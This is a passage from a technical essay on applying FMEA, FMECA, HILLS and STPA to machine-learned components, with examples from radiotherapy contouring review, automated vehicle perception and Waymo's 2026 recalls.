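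The physicians made larger changes to the worse contour in 119 of the 169 comparisons, so they did not simply overlook the errors. But they stopped too early, probably because the contour on the screen served as an anchor. They corrected larger errors no better than smaller ones. This is hard to reconcile with De Kerf and colleagues' view that large deviations are easy to detect and only "mid-level" errors are a problem, although Guberina and colleagues may not have tested errors large enough to be obvious.

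Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that a contour is right. In the prostate study by Arjmandi and colleagues, two oncologists agreed much more closely when both edited the software's contours than when they drew their own. But the edited contours of the prostate and rectum were generally no more accurate than the hand-drawn ones when measured against a consensus of three experts.

### The reviewer as a step with its own row

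A driver who might brake appears on the car's worksheet only as a compensating provision. The reviewing oncologist is also a compensating provision, but in a process FMEA the review is a step of its own, with failure modes and effects. The following rows are an illustration that uses the average correction measured by Guberina and colleagues:

| Column | Contouring | Review | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
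| Failure mode | Target 10 mm short on one side | Target still 7 mm short after correction | Dose shaped to a target that is too small |
| Cause | Unusual anatomy | Contouring error; reviewer anchored on the contour shown | Review error |
| Effect on the next step | Reviewer starts from a wrong contour | Planner receives a wrong contour | Machine delivers too little dose to one strip |
| End effect | Tumour may grow back | Tumour may grow back | Tumour may grow back |
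| Compensating provision | Review, which removes about 3 mm | Safety margin | None that is independent of the contour |

The reviewer can reduce an error before it reaches the next step, much as the tracker compensates for nine missed frames, so the row has to include the size of the error before and after review.

The safety margin compensates for part of the contouring error that remains after correction. Guberina and colleagues calculated the dose to the strips that remained outside the corrected contours. With a 3 mm margin, 3 of the 13 strips got less than 95% of the prescribed dose, and with a 7 mm margin only one did. The strips were small, typically 1.4% of the target. But the margin is meant to cover movement, and any part of it that makes up for a wrong contour can no longer do that.

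On the Task Group 100 scale, a failure that goes undetected more than 20% of the time gets a D of 10. Physicists without a checklist missed 32% of the planted errors, so their review gets a 10, the same as no review. With the checklist they missed 12%, which brings D below 10. All eight physicists caught the wrong-target error with the checklist, but a sample that small is still compatible with a miss rate of about 30%.

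In the 2023 paper, the wrong automatic target contour has a severity of 5, an occurrence of 9 and a D of 6, which gives the 270. If the only check is a physicist who does not regard targets as part of the job, D should be 10 and the RPN 450. (Two other RPNs in the same table do not match their scores. The missing slices have 4 × 3 × 5, which is 60 and not the printed 120.)

A single D cannot describe a partial correction, because the error was neither caught nor missed. The analyst can define D as the chance that a *harmful* error remains after the review, which requires deciding how many millimetres are harmful. That threshold depends on the margin, so a hospital that reduces its margins has to rescore the contouring row even if the software and reviewers stay the same.

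Mercolli and colleagues suggest making two passes. In the first, the analyst ignores all existing checks, which is why their unreliable model has a D of 10. In the second, the analyst lowers D to account for the physicians' review, because in a fault tree the harm requires both a faulty output and a failure to notice it. Separating the passes keeps the credit for the review visible, and the analyst can withdraw it if a test goes badly, as the Houston team did. The credit also needs updating, since a reviewer can become as inattentive as the test operator in Tempe. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a guide for radiologists, warns that reviewers may be relying too much on the software if they change its contours less and less and take less time, even though the software has stayed the same.

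### When the process is training a model

Building the contouring network was also a process, in which people collected scans, cleaned the data, and trained and tested the network. The ML FMEA, developed by the self-driving lorry maker Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, applies process FMEA to this kind of work. It divides model development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and includes a template prefilled with failure modes, causes and good practices for each step. In their paper, the developers list the method's expected benefits but leave a worked demonstration to future work.

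One row of the template, from the step "Preprocess Data", reads as follows:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases |
| Best practice | Standardise data cleaning procedures |
| Effect on higher-level system or customer | Left for the user to fill in |

The only hint of an effect is in the cause cell, where poor handling "can introduce biases" in the model. The row doesn't specify which objects a biased detector would miss or what the vehicle would do. This may be related to how Torc adapted the form. In comparing it with an ordinary process FMEA, Torc matches the new cause column to the old effect column, although a separate effect column is still among those each team fills in itself.

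Leaving that column empty is reasonable in a template for several industries, since the same mistake could affect a lorry or a pill factory. But a team that fills in only the severity score has to base it on a guess about the end effect, and the guess is never written down.

To connect the row to the detector's worksheet, the analyst has to name the failure mode that the mistake makes more likely. If many images of overturned lorries lack a label and the cleaning step discards every image without one, the detector is trained on few overturned lorries and misses more of them on the road. The effect entry could then be "overturned lorry not reported for 29 frames or more (1.1.1-A)", a failure mode on the detector sheet from the stationary-vehicle example. That sheet already lists "too few similar vehicles in the training data" among the causes. The existing links lead from this failure mode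 to the collision, and the training row can take its severity from the vehicle sheet.

The link is only a hypothesis until someone measures it. The team could train the detector with and without the discarded images and compare how often each version has long runs of misses. The occurrence scores also have different bases. A single error in the training step gives the same weakness to every vehicle that receives the model. The cleaning step's occurrence score is based on the number of training runs, while the detector's failure rate is measured per approach to a stationary vehicle, so the analyst can't copy one number to the other sheet.

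Testing the finished model is a check like the oncologist's review in radiotherapy, and a test set can hide an error just as a dose plan can hide a wrong contour. If the team prepares its test images with the same cleaning step, the overturned lorries are removed from the test as well, and the detector gets a good score. Torc's template lists a test set derived from the training data as a failure and recommends collecting an independent one.

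Torc describes the ML FMEA as one part of a larger safety case. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by the same first author, adds some of what was missing. In a new "Step Zero", the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before anyone requests data. Another new step covers the labels or reward signals from which the model learns. The follow-up also defines severity, occurrence and detection specifically for machine learning, because the usual definitions had proved ambiguous. With a list of vehicle hazards available from the start, a team can fill in the effect column with something more specific than "bias", but it still has to work out, row by row, which mistake in training leads to which hazard.

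## Where one effect level ends and the next begins

A mistake in data cleaning, a missed lorry and a collision obviously belong on different levels, but the lines between them are less obvious. Analysts use at least four rules to draw them:

- Parts breakdown: a level ends at the edge of an assembly, as in the Department of Defense standard.
- Interfaces: a level ends wherever an output leaves a module.
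- Supplier's boundary: a level ends where the delivered product ends, and the customer analyses the rest.
- ISO 21448: the lines run between an insufficiency in an element, hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, and harm to people.

*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) gives the definitions behind the interface rule. An error is a wrong state inside a module. It becomes a failure only when it reaches the interface where the module delivers its output. The next module then receives the failure as an external fault.

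### Four rules and one missed vehicle

Suppose the detector misses the stationary vehicle for 29 frames and the tracker maintains the vehicle's track through the first nine. For the supplier's boundary in the table, suppose also that a supplier sells the detector on its own.

| Rule | Local effect | Next effect | Last effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts breakdown | Detector's list lacks the vehicle | Perception subsystem's list lacks the vehicle | Collision |
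| Interfaces | Detector's list lacks the vehicle | Tracker drops the vehicle, then the planner stops asking for braking | Brakes release |
| Supplier's boundary | Detector's list lacks the vehicle | Customer's software receives an incomplete list | Unknown to the supplier |
| ISO 21448 | Detector's list lacks the vehicle | Car does not brake for two seconds | Collision injures someone |

All four rules give the same local effect but differ on nearly everything after it. Under the interface rule, taken literally, the collision is not an effect at any level, because it is not the output of any module.

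When the detector misses the vehicle for three frames, the approaches differ in other ways. The subsystem's list still contains the vehicle, so there is almost no next-higher effect under the parts breakdown, and the chain ends at the tracker under the interface rule. A supplier who sells only the detector still has a failure to report, because its product output an incomplete list, but one who sells the detector and tracker as a single unit does not. Under ISO 21448, the miss has no hazardous consequence because the car behaves normally.

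The rules also respond differently when someone changes the design but the car behaves the same:

| Change | Parts breakdown | Interfaces | Supplier's boundary | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker moves from perception to planning on the drawing | Next-higher effect changes | No change | No change | No change |
| Carmaker buys detector and tracker as one unit | No change unless someone redraws the breakdown | No change | Local effect moves to the tracker's output | No change |
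| One network replaces all the modules | Middle level disappears | Intermediate effects disappear | Depends on who sells the network | Behaviour and harm stay the same |

ISO 21448 gives the most stable boundaries between effect levels, so it is the best choice for the upper levels, but it is too coarse for anyone who has to repair the system. It has no level between "vehicle missed" and "no braking" for the tracker, whose tolerance determines whether the miss matters. A sensible compromise is to use interfaces as the boundaries inside the vehicle and the ISO 21448 boundaries above them, and to record this in the ground rules before filling in any rows.

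### The rules behind the earlier cases

None of the earlier analyses states its rule outright, but their entries show which one they followed:

| Case | Rule | Last effect recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima) | Interfaces up to the braking command, then ISO 21448 | Injury class |
| Tempe crash (NTSB) | Order of events, without levels | Death |
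| Speed-limit signs (Campean and colleagues) | Interfaces between functions | Sign reader's output |
| Camera faults (Ceccarelli and Secci) | Camera's boundary in the FMEA, whole car in the simulation | Collision |
| Radiotherapy (De Kerf and colleagues) | Steps of the workflow | Incorrect treatment |
| Eclipse S-CORE template | Supplier's boundary | Effect on the component |
| Torc's ML FMEA template | Steps of model development | Left to the user |

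None of them separates effect levels mainly by the parts breakdown that the classical standard prescribes, probably because engineers who work on software have drawings of the data flow rather than of assemblies. Campean and colleagues come closest, because they split the sign reader into lower-level functions.

This makes it risky to copy entries from one analysis into another. An "effect" in the sign-reader analysis would be a wrong speed limit, while in the camera study it is either an altered image or a crash.

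### How far down to go

The levels below the detector are harder to define. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, propose a method called HILLS with three levels: the system, the life cycle of the model, and the inside of the network. Their example is an underwater robot that finds a dock with a camera and an object detector. These are three of their rows:

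| Level | Step or part | Deviation | Hazard or latent hazard | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic trajectory | No data from the sensor |
| Life cycle | Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make mistakes when labelling |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs | Wrong hyperparameter setting |

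(A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate.)

Qi and colleagues call the entries on the two lower levels "latent hazards" because they cannot lead directly to an accident. In a classical FMECA, an effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up, but these levels don't work that way. The level above the network is the life cycle, and failures there cause failures in the network. People mislabel images, training then produces a worse network, and the network's wrong outputs send the robot off course. A wrong output from the network does not cause anyone to mislabel an image. The life cycle therefore comes before the other two levels in time and contains neither of them.

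The row for the inside of the network confirms this, since its cause, a wrong hyperparameter setting, is also a step on the life-cycle level. Qi and colleagues also list localisation under the life cycle, although the robot performs it while swimming.

Qi and colleagues connect the levels by looking for matching guide words. "No action" at system level and "no localisation" at life-cycle level share the word "no", so the analyst should consider whether one causes the other. A match is at best a prompt for discussion, since they acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective and that the approach works only when analysts pick identical words. Numbered links between worksheets are more reliable, because someone has to assert each one. Qi and colleagues also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to causes and their consequences, but its numbers are only illustrative.

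HILLS is more useful for finding causes. An analysis of the robot alone would probably stop at "misclassification" and leave out labelling mistakes and poisoned training data.

It also has a practical stopping rule. The analyst starts with the system and moves to lower levels only if unmitigated hazards remain. Qi and colleagues assume that measures at the higher levels are easier, which fits the stationary vehicle case quite well, since a longer tracker memory or a separate radar brake may be cheaper than a better detector. The Department of Defense guideline, which is to go down to the lowest items in severity Category I or II, gives no reason to stop inside a network, because any layer might contribute to a fatal miss.

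An analyst who stops at system level can miss a weakness that two systems share. The radar brake appears to be a complete safeguard at that level, and the analyst would have to examine how its developers trained it to discover that it overlooks the same lorries.

For most purposes, the lowest effect level should be the lowest interface where an engineer can compare the signal with what is actually on the road. In a modular car, this is the detector's object list. Layers inside the network have no specified outputs, so by Adee's definitions they can have errors but not failures. Findings about layers, labels or settings belong in the cause column.

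### Conduct or injury as the end effect

The Department of Defense defines the end effect as the effect on the whole system, but its severity categories refer to injury and death. This mismatch hardly matters for a motor in a compressor, but the person hurt by a car is often outside the system. Strictly, then, "car does not brake" is the end effect and "pedestrian dies" is a consequence of it. Adee notes that even the system's outer boundary depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the system is a mobility service instead of a car, it includes other traffic and the road.

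Salay and colleagues explain how hazardous behaviour can lead to harm. In their example, the hazardous behaviour is a car starting a left turn when an oncoming car is too close. Harm follows only if the oncoming car cannot stop, which depends on its driver, its speed and the road. The engineers who design the turning car control its behaviour but not these other factors.

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) uses separate columns for the hazard, the situation and the consequence. When a lane-keeping system fails to recognise lane markings, the hazard is that the car cannot orient itself in its lane. On a motorway, the consequence is that it may drift across lanes and confuse other drivers. On a road with two-way traffic, it may cross into oncoming cars. With only one column, the analyst would have to write out the whole chain for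 every type of road or leave out the milder outcomes.

They also define a "hazardous internal system state", which precedes the car's conduct and occurs when its model of the world differs significantly from the real one. For perception errors, this state arises at the interface between understanding and deciding, because the part that decides has nothing else to check the model against. In the stationary-vehicle worksheets, it corresponds to the perception subsystem's failure mode, a vehicle missing from the planner's list.

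Recall filings in the United States make a similar division. Companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, on a form with one field for the defect and another for the safety risk, "including crash, fire, death, injury". In June 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. The entries in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) fit the effect levels as follows:

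| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defect, as conduct | Car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive there at speed |
| Cause in planning | Car wrongly gives priority to avoiding other freeway hazards |
| Cause in perception | Car does not recognise the construction zone |
| Safety risk | Starts from driving at speed in the zone, which raises the risk |

Waymo joins the two causes with "and/or", but an FMECA would need a row for each, because better recognition of traffic cones would not fix a planner that enters the zone even after the system has detected it. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists the component only as self-driving software, so the official record has no level between the software as a whole and what happens on the road.

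News coverage shortened the chain further. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers only the perception cause, describing repeated failures to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May.

The planning cause needs its own row because a worksheet that lists only missed objects would leave out defects like the one in an earlier Waymo recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the robotaxi may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

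Waymo recalled its cars without waiting for injuries. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reports more than a dozen incidents of cars entering closed zones before the June recall, and a pause in freeway service. In November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that these came after California's motor vehicle department had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries in connection with the closed lanes, but the department still called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

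It is therefore better to end the effect columns with conduct, since conduct can justify action before anyone gets hurt. But conduct alone is a poor guide to repairs. The June and November recalls describe very similar behaviour, and an outsider cannot tell from the descriptions whether the first repair fell short or a different weakness led to the same result. Harm should have its own column, along with the probability that it follows from the conduct.

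### From a crash limit to a miss rate

Once developers separate conduct from harm, they can connect a safety target for the car with a requirement on the detector. Salay and colleagues found that published safety cases usually lacked this connection. One example had a claim about crashes per million miles at the top and a claim about the percentage of traffic lights detected at the bottom, with no argument linking the two.

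Their linking argument starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. They divide this limit among hazardous situations, much like a budget, and then split each share into three factors:

crash probability = how often the situation occurs × how often the detector produces a harmful pattern of misses in it × how often that pattern ends in a crash

A fourth claim is that the harmful patterns cover everything that could go wrong in that situation. Salay and colleagues suggest supporting this claim with FMEA and fault trees. These analyses only have to run from the misperception to the hazardous behaviour, because a separate analysis of the whole vehicle covers the step from behaviour to crash. ISO 21448 draws the same boundary, and here it means the perception team can stop its analysis at the hazardous behaviour.

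The worked example is a car that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h with a lidar detector. At least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the approach count as harmful. Salay and colleagues measured how often the detector missed the car ahead in single frames, took the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, and calculated the probability of 14 misses as if each frame were independent:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
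|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate used in the calculation | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Share of approaches, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Together, these give a harmful pattern in about one of every 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that every such pattern ends in a crash and that the car meets a stopped car every 500 m. That would mean a crash every 5,000 km, which is far too often for a product, although the estimate is meant as an upper limit.

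Almost 90% of this figure comes from crowded scenes, which Salay and colleagues identify as the dominant contribution, but the detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowds than elsewhere. The limit is high because there were only 67 test frames, three of them with a miss. Collecting more images of crowded streets would probably reduce the calculated risk more than improving the detector.

The independence assumption matters even more. If misses were fully dependent from frame to frame, a 5.2% miss rate would mean a crash about every 10 km. Salay and colleagues accept that independence fails for unusual cars, which the detector is likely to miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of this kind, these cars would add ten times the total risk in their calculation.

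The numbers in the example are unreliable, but the structure is worth using. When developers retrain the detector, they only have to measure the miss rates again, because the situations, harmful patterns and test sets stay the same. The structure also makes it clear that the result depends on a weak step, which is working out how single misses combine into runs.

### Components rated as not safety-critical

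Deriving requirements from vehicle-level hazards works only if developers do not exclude the component at the start. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm is (severity, S), how often the situation arises (exposure, E), and how easily the driver can prevent the harm (controllability, C). Together, these ratings give a safety level from A to D or, for lower risks, "QM" (quality management), which means that ordinary quality processes are enough.

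In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that engineers wrongly treat QM components as harmless. Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. A perception component decides whether the car is on one. If the car is on a similar road next to a motorway, the component may mistake it for the motorway, and the system offers hands-off driving where it cannot steer safely. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

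Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. Raising the exposure by one class, to E3, would change the rating to safety level A. For the same severity and controllability, ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk, however rare the situation is.

The rating is low because the driver remains responsible. But the driver is a weak compensating provision here, since the component's error is what leads the driver to let go of the wheel. An FMECA would handle this better. It would assign the row Category II because the possible injuries are severe, regardless of how rare the situation is or what the driver might do.

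Abbaspour and colleagues establish that a QM rating does not settle whether the component is dangerous. They assume, for discussion, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit, but they do not show that it does.

Their proposed requirements also have a gap between levels. They allow one false classification of the road in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 km. Their example of a target for the vehicle is one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet both, at most one false classification in 1,000 could lead to such an event, and the paper gives no evidence for that ratio. (The same requirement asks for 99% correct classifications. At five outputs a second, this would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours instead of one.)

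### Feedback, interaction and shared causes

All four rules assume that a failure's effects form a chain, though they differ about where to divide it into levels. The main objection to FMECA for learned systems is that many accidents do not follow such a chain.

One problem is feedback. When the tracker drops the stationary vehicle, the car speeds up, which changes its next sensor readings and may restore the detection or make it harder. The driver is also part of a loop, because drivers learn to stop watching a system that has worked for months.

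Accidents can also happen when parts interact badly without any of them failing. In Tempe, the software discarded the woman's movement history and held back the brakes, as its developers intended.

Shared causes of failure may be the most serious problem for learned components. Suppose the main detector and a separate emergency brake each miss one stationary vehicle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same vehicle once in a million. But suppose both teams trained on images with hardly any overturned lorries, and half of each system's misses are overturned lorries that the other system misses too. Both systems then miss one vehicle in 2,000, 500 times as often. The worksheet would still list the brake as a compensating provision and mark the collision as a double failure.

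Adee makes a related criticism of fault trees, which usually treat basic events as independent although the conditions on a road influence each other. For example, Salay and colleagues point out that rain or snow that reduces visibility is more likely when the road is slippery. The detector then misses more vehicles just when the car needs more room to stop.

The best-known alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats safety as a problem of control and doesn't start from failed parts. Applied to the stationary vehicle, its four steps could look like this:

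1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injury, and the hazard is a car that is too close to a stationary vehicle to stop.
2. Draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The driver supervises the planner, the planner commands the brakes, and the perception subsystem reports to the planner.
3. Look for unsafe control actions by asking when a command would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong or badly timed. Here, the planner stops braking while a stationary vehicle is ahead.
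4. Find scenarios that could lead to this action. The tracker may have dropped the vehicle, or the planner may know about it but give priority to another hazard.

The second scenario in step 4 involves no missed object. It resembles the planning cause in Waymo's June filing, and an analyst who started from the detector would never reach it. STPA also has levels, but they are based on control. The planner is above the brakes because it commands them, although it does not contain them.

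FMECA does allow for second failures when the first is undetectable, as a missed vehicle usually is. An analyst can also give a shared cause its own row. For example, the analyst could list "too few overturned lorries in the training data" as a failure mode on a sheet for model development and link it to both the detector and the emergency brake. This works only if somebody suspects the shared cause and the two suppliers are willing to compare their training data.

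STPA does not estimate likelihood, so it cannot rank scenarios by risk. Adee points out that it supports reasoning about causes but does not model how complicated causes combine, so it would not calculate the "one in 2,000" above either. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier than STPA to carry out and explain. Molloy and McDermid report difficulties applying STPA when a driver and a system share control, although they say analysts can extend it.

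Molloy and McDermid also see merit in STPA for the whole vehicle, but for sensing they prefer methods that follow the flow of information. STPA and FMECA fit together well in the missed-vehicle example because "Planner stops braking" is both an unsafe control action in STPA and the vehicle-level failure mode in the FMECA. STPA can therefore supply the upper levels, including interactions that no single FMECA row would reveal. The FMECA can then trace how many missed frames lead to this failure and how often that happens.

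No published study appears to have applied both FMEA and STPA to the same learned component, so it is unclear how much each would miss. The closest is *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, in which Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) introduced the two methods to 30 practitioners at six companies and asked for their first reactions. They conclude that both could give useful structure to risk assessment but would be hard to fit into the machine learning industry's fast pace. The interviews concerned social and ethical risks, such as unfair treatment by an algorithm, and only two of the participants were engineers who build the systems. A direct test would have two teams each apply one method to the same detector, tracker and planner, then compare their findings with the failures that later occur on the road.
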